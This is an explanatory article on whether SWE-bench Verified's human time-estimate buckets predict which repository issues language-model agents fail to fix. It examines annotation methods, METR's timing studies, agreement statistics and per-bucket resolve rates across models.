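# Does the time an engineer would need predict which repository issues a language model fails to fix?

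## What are the time estimates, and what counts as a model failure?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing language models that repair software. It consists of 500 problems reported in twelve open-source Python projects, with tests to check whether a repair works. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 such problems that Carlos Jimenez and colleagues had put together the year before. Each of the 500 problems has a rough estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need to fix it. The estimate is one of four ranges, or time buckets: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours.

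People who give work to language models would like to know beforehand which tasks the models will fail, and the time a person would need is an obvious predictor to try. A model seems more likely to fail at a task that takes a person an afternoon than at one that takes ten minutes. Checking this requires a human time estimate and the model's result for every problem, and both are less straightforward than they seem.

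### From a bug report to a verdict

An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, usually on GitHub, where users report bugs or request features by opening issues. A developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code. If the maintainers (the developers who look after the project) accept the request, they merge it. SWE-bench's tasks come from merged pull requests that fixed a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. The merged code change is called the reference patch.

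OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an issue from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good task. Someone had called `kernS`, a SymPy function that turns text into a mathematical expression, on `(2*x)/(x-1)` and got an error, because the function used a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. The issue contains little more than the call and the error message.

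The model receives that text and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, but not the reference patch, the tests or the discussion under the issue. It has to find the function among the project's files, work out why `kern` has no value on this input, and change the code. It then submits a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add.

A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. For the SymPy issue, the pull request added a line requiring that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the developers' fix, and they check that a patch hasn't broken existing behavior. A patch resolves the issue only if every test in both sets passes. If a model's patch makes `kernS` return the right expression but breaks its handling of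 another input that an existing test covers, the issue counts as unresolved, with no partial credit.

A model resolves an issue if its patch passes all the required tests, and otherwise fails it. The resolve rate is the share of issues it resolves. Test results don't always reflect the quality of a patch, because a correct fix can fail a faulty test. The evaluation organisation METR also found in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would turn down some patches that pass every test.

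Some failures have little to do with programming. A language model cannot open files or run commands by itself, so it works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a working environment. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that some models were often unable to call the tools their scaffold offered, and each of those runs counted as a failure. They also report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resolved 23% of the issues with one scaffold and 33.2% with another, a difference of about fifty issues. The scaffold still matters for newer models. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% with a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and 76.4% with OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. Strictly speaking, the agent fails rather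 than the model, so a comparison between models is fair only if they use the same scaffold.

### Where the estimates come from

Some issue texts in the original SWE-bench were too vague to tell what the fix should do, and some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers with Python experience check a random sample of 1,699 issues. Each developer first had to pass an onboarding test based on 50 issues that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. The developers did not have to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to get to know the code. Three developers judged each issue separately.

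The annotators' main job was to give two grades from 0 to 3, one for how underspecified the issue text was and one for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. They estimated the time afterwards. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) describes the time estimate as supplementary information that played no part in deciding which issues were sound. It estimates that the whole campaign took about 2,265 hours of labelling. With three annotators for each of 1,699 issues, that comes to roughly 27 minutes per annotation. In that time, an annotator read the issue, the fix and the tests, answered all the questions and wrote out reasons. The time estimates are opinions about how long the work would take, because nobody was timed fixing the issues.

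The question in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* required annotators to imagine "an experienced software engineer who had a few hours to familiarize themselves" with the project's code, and to estimate how long this person would need to make sense of the issue, work out a fix and write the code for it. The estimate excludes the hours of familiarisation, and the question does not mention writing tests or getting the change through review. If the issue text was too vague to act on, annotators were to assume that someone had already clarified what the fix should achieve, but not how to achieve it.

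OpenAI also assumes that the imagined engineer finds the solution, though it expects that a typical engineer would in practice resolve fewer than 100% of the issues. An estimate of 30 minutes is therefore the time an engineer would need if they succeeded. It leaves out the chance that the engineer gets stuck, whereas a model's result depends on whether it fixes the issue.

The annotators also knew the answer. The form told them to open the original pull request before doing anything else, and it displayed the reference patch and the new tests one section ahead of the time question. Finding the faulty line can be a large part of a repair, and someone who has already seen the line may well underrate the search. (METR had engineers fix six of the issues, and they often took much longer than 15 minutes over ones labelled as shorter than that, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long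 Software Tasks* (2025).)

Annotators who can see the reference patch appear to base their time estimates partly on its size. In *SWE-bench Multimodal*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) used the same four buckets for 100 issues from JavaScript projects, again with three annotators for each. The annotators later named patch size as one of their strongest signals. Of the 13 issues they placed under 15 minutes, 12 had patches of ten lines or fewer, and the six they placed over 4 hours had patches of 186 to 2,682 lines. They gave lower estimates when a detailed report included code to reproduce the bug, and higher ones when a small edit took a lot of context to find. The estimates therefore reflect some judgement beyond patch size, but they clearly reflect patch size too. OpenAI's form encourages this by listing more than 100 changed lines as a sign of the longest bucket.

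OpenAI then combined the three annotators' answers into one label. According to *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on producing artificial bugs for training, the label is the majority choice if there was one and the median otherwise. If the answers were "under 15 minutes", "15 minutes to 1 hour" and "1 to 4 hours", the label is "15 minutes to 1 hour". If two annotators chose "under 15 minutes" and the third chose "over 4 hours", the label is "under 15 minutes" and doesn't reflect the third estimate, which is at least sixteen times as long. For the two quality grades, OpenAI instead kept the most severe of the three answers.

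The published agreement figures only partly show how often annotators disagreed about time. Oliva and colleagues calculated agreement for the two quality grades with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.24 for the issue texts and 0.41 for the tests, both poor. They did not calculate it for the time answers. In the JavaScript study, agreement on time was much better, at 0.78 on a similar scale (Fleiss' kappa), but the annotators were the paper's own authors, who could reach agreement more easily than 93 recruits in a campaign.

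### How many issues each bucket holds

Yang and colleagues report that the four buckets, from shortest to longest, make up 38.8%, 52.2%, 8.4% and 0.6% of the released set of 500, which is 194, 261, 42 and 3 issues. Vals AI, which breaks down its scores by bucket, lists the same counts. OpenAI's post correctly gives 45 issues over an hour, but its figure of 196 under 15 minutes seems to be a slip. The table sets these figures beside the shares in the 1,699 sampled issues, along with the average number of lines in the reference patch, which Brand and Denain give for the three shorter buckets.

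| Time bucket | Kind of change the form gives as an example | Share of the 1,699 | Share of the 500 | Issues in the 500 | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Trivial, such as adding assertions to a function | 24.5% | 38.8% | 194 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | Small, but needs some thought | 53.3% | 52.2% | 261 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 19.4% | 8.4% | 42 | 50 |
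| Over 4 hours | Obscure, needs a lot of research, over 100 lines | 2.8% | 0.6% | 3 | – |

Issues estimated to take more than an hour made up 22% of the sample but make up 9% of the benchmark. The drop happened in the quality check, which removed an issue if any one of its three annotators gave it a severe grade. The check removed 68.3% of the sample and left about 540 issues. About one in eight of the long issues passed (45 of roughly 377), compared with more than one in three of the roughly 1,322 shorter ones. OpenAI did not want this drop, and it kept as many of the remaining long issues as possible and filled the other places at random from the shorter ones.

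Long issues probably fare worse because their text leaves more decisions open and there are more details that a test might check without warning. Brand and Denain point out that the selection favours small, isolated bugs even before the annotators see them, since it only admits merged pull requests that also change the tests. The annotators then remove issues that an engineer with more context might have solved. The 45 long issues that remain are unusual because three people found each of them clear and fairly tested, and they may be easier for models than long issues in general.

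There are also very few long issues, with 42 in the 1-to-4-hour bucket and three in the longest. Resolving one more issue raises an agent's resolve rate by half a percentage point in the shortest bucket, by 2.4 points in the 1-to-4-hour bucket and by 33 points in the longest. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT 5.4 resolved 78.2% of all issues and none of the three longest, while Mistral Large 3 resolved 41.4% of all issues and one of the three longest. That one issue is too small a difference to show that Mistral's model is better at long jobs. In the 1-to-4-hour bucket, an agent that resolves half the issues still has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. SWE-bench Verified is therefore mostly useful for comparing failures on very short jobs with failures on fairly short ones.

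The best models leave even fewer failures to study. By September 2026 the top score had reached 97%, or 15 failures among 500 issues, and Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark. Most of the available failures come from weaker or older models.

### Reading R², rank correlation and AUC

Most studies of this question report their results as one of three numbers. Four invented issues show how each works. Ten agents have tried every issue, and the last column gives one agent's results.

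| Issue | Estimated minutes | Agents that failed, of ten | One agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Resolved |
| B | 30 | 4 | Failed |
| C | 60 | 3 | Resolved |
| D | 240 | 8 | Failed |

R² measures how much better a fitted line predicts the outcome than the plain average does. In the example, the average number of failures is 4, and guessing 4 for every issue gives errors of 3, 0, 1 and 4, whose squares add up to 26. The best straight line through the four points, with minutes on one axis and failures on the other, reduces that sum to about 3.3. R² is therefore 1 − 3.3/26, or 0.87, which is usually described as time "explaining" 87% of the variation in failures. An R² of 0 would mean that the line predicts no better than the average. For a straight line, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of only 0.25.

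Rank correlation, or Spearman's ρ, uses only the order of the numbers, not their sizes. The order is A, B, C, D by time and A, C, B, D by failures. Only B and C have swapped places, so ρ is 0.8. It would be 1 if the orders matched, −1 if one were the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they were unrelated. Replacing the minutes with their logarithms would change R² slightly but would not change ρ.

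In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) define the difficulty of an issue as the share of agents that failed on it, as in the example. When they split the agents tested on SWE-bench Verified into two groups, for instance by date or by maker, ρ between the two groups' difficulty rankings ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. When they predicted difficulty from features of the task, such as the length of the issue text and the size of the patch, ρ ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 on benchmarks not used to train the predictor.

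AUC uses only whether each issue was resolved. It is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen failure as harder than a randomly chosen success. The agent in the last column failed on B and D and resolved A and C, which makes four pairs. Estimated time ranks three of them correctly (B against A, D against A, D against C) and one incorrectly (B against C), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

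A tie counts as half a correct answer, and time buckets produce many ties. Two issues picked at random from SWE-bench Verified fall in the same bucket about 43% of the time, and the label then gives no help in predicting which one the model fails. Even if human time predicted failure very well, four coarse buckets would score below 1 unless failures began exactly at a bucket boundary.

AUC can also mislead when a study pools results from several agents. Suppose a strong agent resolves eight of ten issues and a weak one resolves two of the same ten. A predictor that uses no information about the issues, and rates every attempt by the weak agent as more likely to fail, gets an AUC of 0.8. Lee and colleagues cite a real case, from work by Krsteski and Meyer, in which a predictor that gave every task the same difficulty reached an AUC of 0.715. A pooled AUC of about 0.7 may therefore reflect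 only differences in ability between agents. Testing whether human time predicts failure requires comparing issues for the same agent, or comparing the pooled AUC with the AUC that agent ability alone would give.

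## How well do the estimates match the time people really take?

METR has timed skilled engineers on six of the 500 issues. The labels turned out to be much too low for most of the short jobs and about right for the long ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes seven runs by METR's baseliners, professionals whom it pays to do tasks so that it can record how long they take. Four of the issues came from the under-15-minutes bucket, and the baseliners needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for them. Only the 8-minute run fits the label. The other two issues came from the 1-to-4-hour bucket, and both took between two and three hours. (The paper lists no separate time for the seventh run.)

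To compare the labels with measured times, METR converted each bucket to a single time by taking the geometric mean of its two ends, which is the square root of their product. The bucket from 15 minutes to 1 hour becomes √(15 × 60), or 30 minutes, and the 1-to-4-hour bucket becomes 120 minutes. The shortest bucket becomes 3.9 minutes, which implies that METR put its lower end at about one minute. The geometric mean suits working times because a few very slow runs would dominate an arithmetic mean.

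The four short issues took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. That is more than eight times the 3.9 minutes METR assigned to their bucket, and slightly more than the 30 minutes it assigned to the next bucket. For the long issues, the measured average was 131.6 minutes, close to the assigned 120.

The labels put the two groups in the right order, since both long issues took longer than any of the short ones. But the labels imply that a long issue takes about 31 times as long as a short one, and the measured times differed by a factor of four. This kind of error has little effect on a study that only ranks issues, but a study that uses the minutes themselves has a scale that is badly stretched at the short end. METR warns that this makes weaker models look less capable than they are.

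METR didn't time anyone on issues in the middle bucket, though, which holds 261 of the 500 issues. Two of the four short issues took more than an hour, which is longer than the middle bucket's upper limit. If such underestimates are common, many issues in the two shortest buckets, which make up 91% of the benchmark, are ranked in the wrong order.

Four issues can't establish much about a bucket of 194, though METR did pick them at random. If working times are roughly log-normal, as METR found for its other tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the typical time in this bucket runs from about 6 minutes to about 3 hours. That excludes 3.9 minutes but leaves a wide range of times possible. If the label were right for four short issues in five, a random draw of four would contain three or more overruns only about 3% of the time, compared with about 31% if it were right for half. So the label is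 probably wrong for a good share of the short issues, but it could still be right for half. Brand and Denain call the estimates too optimistic because of these runs, but they also caution that the sample is too small for strong conclusions.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the annotators. OpenAI asked them to estimate the time for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR describes its measured times as those of a baseliner "without context", though Brand and Denain point out that it does not specify how well the engineers knew these repositories.

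The recorded times may also include activities the annotators had no reason to count. METR watched recordings of 50 runs on its other tasks and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit, which is up to about 11 minutes. Subtracting 11 minutes would bring the 26-minute run down to the 15-minute boundary, but the two slowest runs would still last 56 and 73 minutes.

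### Issues from METR's own repository

A second METR experiment compares how long tasks take people who know the code and people who don't. METR took five recent issues from its staff's real work on an internal repository and split one that described two separate jobs, making six tasks. The repository's maintainers recorded their time on each task, and METR also has times from outside baseliners for four of them. It ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on all six. Neither the issues nor their fixes were in these models' training data.

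METR had maintainers score each solution after reading it as they would a pull request, and did not require that tests could check the fixes. A score of 1 meant that they could merge the solution as it stood, 0.75 that they could merge it despite small blemishes, 0.25 that it needed minor changes first, and 0 that it was wrong and needed fundamental rework. METR also had contractors try the scoring, but they were much less consistent, with correlations of 50–60% compared with 88–91% for maintainers.

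| Issue | Maintainer's time | Baseliner's time | Baseliner's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

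The model columns show average scores over five or six runs, except for Issue 11, which each model tried 8 to 12 times. All three models date from 2024, and current agents are far stronger, so the scores are better for comparing the issues than for judging what agents can do now.

The baseliners took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Issue 8 gives an idea of why. Apart from the title, its text is a single sentence mentioning that "the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs". A maintainer knows which part of the code this refers to and what the reweighting should look like. The baseliner had to work out both, and their solution after 113 minutes still needed changes before it could be merged. The true gap for this issue is therefore larger than the gap between the two measured times.

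Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files, was the simplest for the maintainers and took them about five minutes. A baseliner needed more than an hour and a half. The three models made about 30 attempts in total, and none succeeded. GPT-4o's average score of 0.02 over twelve runs corresponds to one run scoring 0.25.

METR concluded that the time maintainers take is a poor predictor of model performance on these issues, and that the models did about as well as the baseliners' times would suggest. It wrote cautiously that its measure of model ability "may have better correspondence to the labor of a low-context human".

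There is fairly good evidence that maintainers' times aren't equivalent to baseliners' times. On METR's other tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded about half the time when a task took baseliners 29 minutes, and o1 when it took them 39 minutes. If the two kinds of times were equivalent, both models should have fixed a 20-minute issue more often than not. Issues 8 and 10 each took a maintainer 20 minutes, but the two models scored zero in all 20 of their runs on them. Strict reviewers can't explain this, because a solution scored zero only if it was fundamentally wrong. However, the 20 runs cover only two issues, and either could be unusually hard for models for some other reason.

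The evidence for baseliner time is weaker because it rests on only four issues. From shortest to longest baseliner time, they are 9-2, 1, 11 and 8, and o1 did well on the first two and failed the last two. If an average above 0.5 counts as a success, baseliner time has an AUC of 1. But a random ordering would also put the two failures last one time in six. The drop is also too sudden for time to explain, since o1 averaged 0.875 on an issue that took 81 minutes and zero on one that took 93.

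Maintainer time ranked the same four issues slightly worse than baseliner time did, with an AUC of 0.75. The whole difference comes from Issue 11, which ties with the two issues that o1 fixed. METR's stronger point is that maintainer minutes are on a different scale from baseliner minutes.

Issue 11 could not have been in SWE-bench Verified, because every issue there needs a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, and comments don't change how a program behaves. The benchmark may contain other issues that are quick for maintainers and hard for everyone else, but Issue 11 doesn't show how common they are.

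### Three meanings of "human time"

"Human time" can mean an annotator's guess, the time taken by someone who knows the code, or the time taken by a skilled newcomer, and the choice can change which bucket an issue falls in. Issue 1 took a maintainer 5 minutes and a skilled newcomer 81 minutes, which puts it in the shortest bucket by the first measure and the 1-to-4-hour bucket by the second. All four issues with both kinds of timing fall in the 1-to-4-hour bucket by newcomer time. By maintainer time, three are under 15 minutes and one is between 15 minutes and an hour.

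On Issues 1, 8, 9-2 and 11, the baseliners were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers, but the extra time varied much less. They needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 more minutes, whether the job took a maintainer 5 minutes or 20. This looks like a roughly fixed amount of time spent finding one's way around an unfamiliar project, which greatly lengthens a five-minute job but would hardly affect a long one. It would also explain why, in METR's runs on SWE-bench Verified, most of the short issues took much longer than estimated and the long ones didn't. Four issues are too few to be confident about this, and they all come from one repository.

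A fixed amount of added time like this would not change the order of the issues, but it would make the times for short issues proportionally closer, so small differences between people could easily reverse their order. A baseliner who happens to know the right tool can finish an issue half an hour sooner, which is enough to change the ranking among issues that all take about an hour and a half.

The SWE-bench Verified labels are guesses at how long an issue would take an engineer who knows the code better than a newcomer but less well than a maintainer. METR describes them as meant to represent the time a maintainer with a lot of context would need, but OpenAI's question described someone with less context. Oliva and colleagues often needed up to two hours to get used to a new project when they labelled issues themselves, so a few hours with the code may cover much of the initial learning.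 But a few hours don't give an engineer what METR means by context, such as a memory of past bugs in the same package that helps a maintainer guess the cause of a new one.

METR thinks its baseliners know less about the code than an average employee would, which lengthens its measured times. It also thinks they are more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens them. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out. The measured times are specific to this group, and an ordinary contractor might take longer than a baseliner.

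The time a newcomer needs is less clearly the right comparison for a model on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's internal repository. An agent, like a newcomer, starts on an issue without having worked on the project. But the benchmark's twelve projects are popular and public, and Brand and Denain think models have probably encountered their structure, conventions and even specific issues during training. A model may therefore know Django, the web framework that supplies nearly half the issues, better than a hired engineer who has never opened its code.

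Models and newcomers also got stuck on different things in METR's study. The newcomers often didn't know the repository's tools and methods, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data and the steps that process it). The models knew the tools but seemed to struggle with the larger context of a real codebase. When newcomers and models struggle with an issue for unrelated reasons, the time newcomers take is only a rough guide to whether a model will fail.

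### How far annotators agree

If three people give very different estimates for one issue, the label depends on which three OpenAI asked. No one has published how closely the 93 developers agreed on the time question. Oliva and colleagues calculated agreement only for the two quality grades, where it was poor.

Their own attempt at labelling suggests why. Seven software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional experience, graded 840 issues from a similar collection, with two people grading each issue. They practised for a week on OpenAI's published annotations, then met at least once a week to discuss disagreements. Even with the four grades reduced to pass or fail, agreement never reached 0.67, the level they treated as the minimum for reliable labels. Weekly agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue texts and from −0.01 to 0.39 for the tests.

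Agreement on the tests was highest in the first week, when many of the issues came from a project the team had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they reached a project whose subject they didn't know well enough. Similarly, METR's maintainers scored solutions far more consistently than its contractors did. OpenAI's annotators weren't necessarily experts in the projects either. It is reasonable to expect time estimates to be less consistent too when annotators don't know the project, since judging how long a bug takes to find requires some idea of how the code fits together. But this is an inference from judgments about tests and solutions, not from time estimates themselves.

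The time labels also seem more reliable than the quality grades. The three annotators in the JavaScript study by Yang and colleagues agreed well on time. *SWE-smith* adds indirect evidence from the 1,699 issues themselves. It reports that a language model trained to predict the time label from the issue text and the patch was right on 75.3% of the issues held back for testing. Always answering "15 minutes to 1 hour" would be right for about 53% of the sample. No model could have beaten that by so much if the annotators had chosen labels more or less at random.

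However, annotators can agree and still be wrong. Three annotators who have all seen the solution may all underestimate how long it takes to find. Taking the majority answer removes some of the scatter between their estimates, but it doesn't correct a bias they share. METR's 67-minute and 84-minute runs are the kind of evidence that can expose such a bias.

Later benchmarks have tried to get more consistent labels without timing anyone. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers several programming languages and follows OpenAI's annotation guidelines, 68 hired annotators worked in pairs. Both members of a pair labelled each issue independently, then reviewed each other's answers and agreed on one. An internal team wrote reference answers and required the hired annotators to match them at least 80% of the time. This should make the labels more consistent, but the reference answers are also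 judgments rather than measured times.

### Effort or patch size?

Brand and Denain report that the average reference patch grows from 5 changed lines in the shortest bucket to 50 in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. Larger changes usually take more work, so annotators would produce a pattern like this if they judged effort perfectly, but also if they glanced at the patch and picked a bucket by its length.

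The annotators' comments in the JavaScript study show that they did more than count lines. They placed one issue with a 163-line patch under 15 minutes because a program had generated those lines, which they rightly ignored. They usually judged a long edit that used mostly the language's basic building blocks to be simpler than a short one that used many parts of the surrounding project, because the short edit required knowing those parts. However, these annotators had created the benchmark themselves and labelled only 100 issues. OpenAI's annotators had far more issues to label, and their form included examples that mention the number of files and lines.

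METR's timings suggest that the annotators relied somewhat too much on patch size. Between the shortest bucket and the 1-to-4-hour bucket, the average patch grows tenfold. METR's values for the labels grow about thirtyfold, but the measured times grew only fourfold. The annotators seem to have treated a very small patch as almost no work, when much of the work in a small fix is finding out where it goes. If an engineer needs 84 minutes for a fix in a bucket that averages five changed lines, most of that time is probably not spent typing. But the fixed amount of time it takes to get to know a project would produce the same pattern, even if the annotators had judged the effort correctly for the engineer they imagined. Telling the two explanations apart would require timing engineers who had already spent a few hours with the code, on issues with small patches and different labels, which METR's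 six issues don't allow.

The annotators could see the finished solution when they estimated how long a fix would take. A manager deciding whether to give an issue to an agent has only the issue text and perhaps some knowledge of the project, and has to guess how large the fix will be. The manager's estimates would probably be further from the real times than OpenAI's labels are. They would also predict model failures less well if the labels predict failures partly because they reflect patch size.

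## How do solve rates change as the estimated time rises?

For most language models, the resolve rate falls with each step up in estimated time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fairly typical case, resolves 83% of the issues estimated to take under 15 minutes, 67% of those between 15 minutes and 1 hour, and 31% of those between 1 and 4 hours. But the strongest models of 2026 resolve nearly all the issues in every time range, and estimated time is a weak predictor of which few they still fail.

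### Models of 2024 and early 2025

*Multi-SWE-bench* reports results on SWE-bench Verified for nine models of this period, alongside results on its own issues. It merges the two longest time buckets into one level of 45 issues. The Agentless scaffold takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault and writing the repair, while SWE-agent and OpenHands let the model choose its next action.

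| Model and scaffold | All issues | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 hour | Over 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SWE-agent | 18.8% | 25.8% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 25.6% | 38.7% | 19.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, Agentless | 36.2% | 55.2% | 28.0% | 2.2% |
| o1, Agentless | 48.2% | 68.0% | 40.2% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 52.2% | 71.6% | 44.8% | 11.1% |

GPT-4o resolved one or two of the 45 long issues, whichever scaffold it used. On the shortest issues, switching from SWE-agent to Agentless doubled its resolve rate.

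*Multi-SWE-bench* concluded that agents could mainly handle issues that take a developer under 15 minutes. That already slightly understated their ability in early 2025, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 139 issues in the shortest time range and 117 in the middle one. The conclusion was accurate for the longest issues, of which the same agent resolved five.

In 2024, OpenAI used the time buckets to check why scores had risen after it filtered out vague and unfairly tested issues. The resolve rate had risen within each bucket, most clearly in the two shortest, so the gain did not come only from removing long issues. Agents had been doing worse on the flawed issues than on sound ones with the same time estimate. The estimates could not reflect this difference because annotators had to assume that each issue was sound.

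Jatin Ganhotra's *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* (2025) splits the benchmark by files instead of time, using results from the end of 2024. Six leading agents resolved 49% to 51% of all issues, but only 8% to 18% of the 71 whose reference patch changes more than one file. OpenAI's form lists editing several files as a sign of a 1-to-4-hour issue, so one would expect roughly this drop from the time labels. The multi-file issues and those estimated to take more than an hour overlap only in part, though, because there are only 45 of the latter.

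### From 8% to 97% on one scaffold

Vals AI has the broadest set of results by bucket. Its table has 88 rows, and 84 of them use mini-SWE-agent, the minimal command-line scaffold. All the rows below use mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | All issues | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 7.8% | 14% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 33.6% | 46% | 28% | 14% | 0% |
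| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 83% | 67% | 31% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

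In all 77 rows from Claude Opus 4.8 down, the resolve rate falls from the shortest time bucket to the second, and again from the second to the third (1 to 4 hours). Five of the eleven rows above Claude Opus 4.8 do not follow this pattern.

As models get stronger, the gap in solve rate between the shortest bucket and the 1-to-4-hour bucket first widens, then narrows. It is 14 points for Command A, which resolves almost no issues, and 59 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4.20 has the widest gap in the table, 66 points, resolving 87% of the shortest issues and 21% of the 1-to-4-hour ones. The gap falls to 48 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 19 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro do slightly better on the 1-to-4-hour issues than on the shortest ones.

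A model that resolves nearly nothing or nearly everything has no room for a large gap in solve rates between buckets, which explains some of the difference between models. Comparing odds, the number of issues resolved for each one failed, avoids most of that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds are about 16 times as high in the shortest bucket as in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. The factor is about 10 for Claude Opus 4.5, about 5 for Claude Opus 4.8, and slightly below 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the gap shrinks in odds too, a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain why it is smaller for the strongest models.

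At least two problems with the benchmark could make solve rates differ less between short and long tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports flawed tests and solutions that had leaked into training data. A model that remembers a fix can reproduce it however long an engineer would need, and a faulty test can fail a correct patch in any time bucket. But better models may also have become good at the longer tasks, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from solve rates alone.

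Two models with the same overall score can differ in how their solve rates change with estimated time. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both resolve 79.6% of the issues. In the first two buckets their rates are close, at 84% and 77% for Claude and 87% and 79% for Gemini. In the 1-to-4-hour bucket, Claude resolves 32 of the 42 issues (76%) and Gemini 21 (50%). This difference could partly be luck, especially since it stands out among 88 rows, but it suggests that a model's total score may not show how weak it is on long issues.

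Scaffold problems can also cause failures that don't become more common as the estimated time rises. GPT 5.5 resolves 31 fewer issues with OpenAI's Codex than with the minimal scaffold. Its rate drops from 92% to 86% in the shortest bucket and from 81% to 74% in the middle one, but stays at 50% for 1 to 4 hours. Issues estimated at under an hour account for 30 of the net loss of 31.

### The bucket that separates strong models from weak ones

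Vals AI finds the clearest differences between models on issues estimated to take 15 minutes to 1 hour, and that models that do well on these issues tend to score higher overall. The first finding holds for most of the range, but it depends on what "clearest" means. The second is nearly guaranteed, because these issues make up 261 of the 500.

Grok 4 Fast resolves 45.4% of all issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolves 70.0%. Their rates differ by 17 percentage points in the shortest bucket, 30 in the middle one and 24 in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. The middle bucket has both the largest difference and the most issues to measure it with. The three differences are about 4, 7 and 3 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference).

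Among stronger models, solve rates rise most on the long issues. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5, the rate rises by 10 points in the shortest bucket, 22 in the middle one and 50 in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. A single long issue therefore distinguishes these two models better than a single issue from the middle bucket. The middle bucket as a whole is still more reliable because it has six times as many issues. The rise there is about 8 standard errors, compared with about 6 in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. The middle bucket also accounts for 58 or 59 of the 103 additional issues that Claude Opus 5 resolves.

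No bucket helps much in ranking the best models. The seven that score 95% or more all solve between 94% and 97% of the issues in the middle bucket and between 96% and 98% in the shortest. Their solve rates for 1 to 4 hours range more widely, from 90% to 100%, but that is a difference of four issues.

### Where one model's failures lie

A bucket can have a high failure rate and still contain less than half of all failures. Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example because it fails often enough to study and its rounded percentages match only one set of whole-number counts.

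| Time bucket | Issues | Resolved | Failed | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 170 | 24 | 12% | 20% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 195 | 66 | 25% | 56% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 17 | 25 | 60% | 21% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 3% |
| All | 500 | 382 | 118 | 24% | 100% |

The failure rate rises from 12% in the shortest bucket to 100% in the longest, but more than three quarters of the failures have an estimate of under an hour. The second-shortest bucket has 66 failures, more than twice as many as the two longer buckets together. The shortest bucket has almost as many failures as the 1-to-4-hour bucket because it has nearly five times as many issues.

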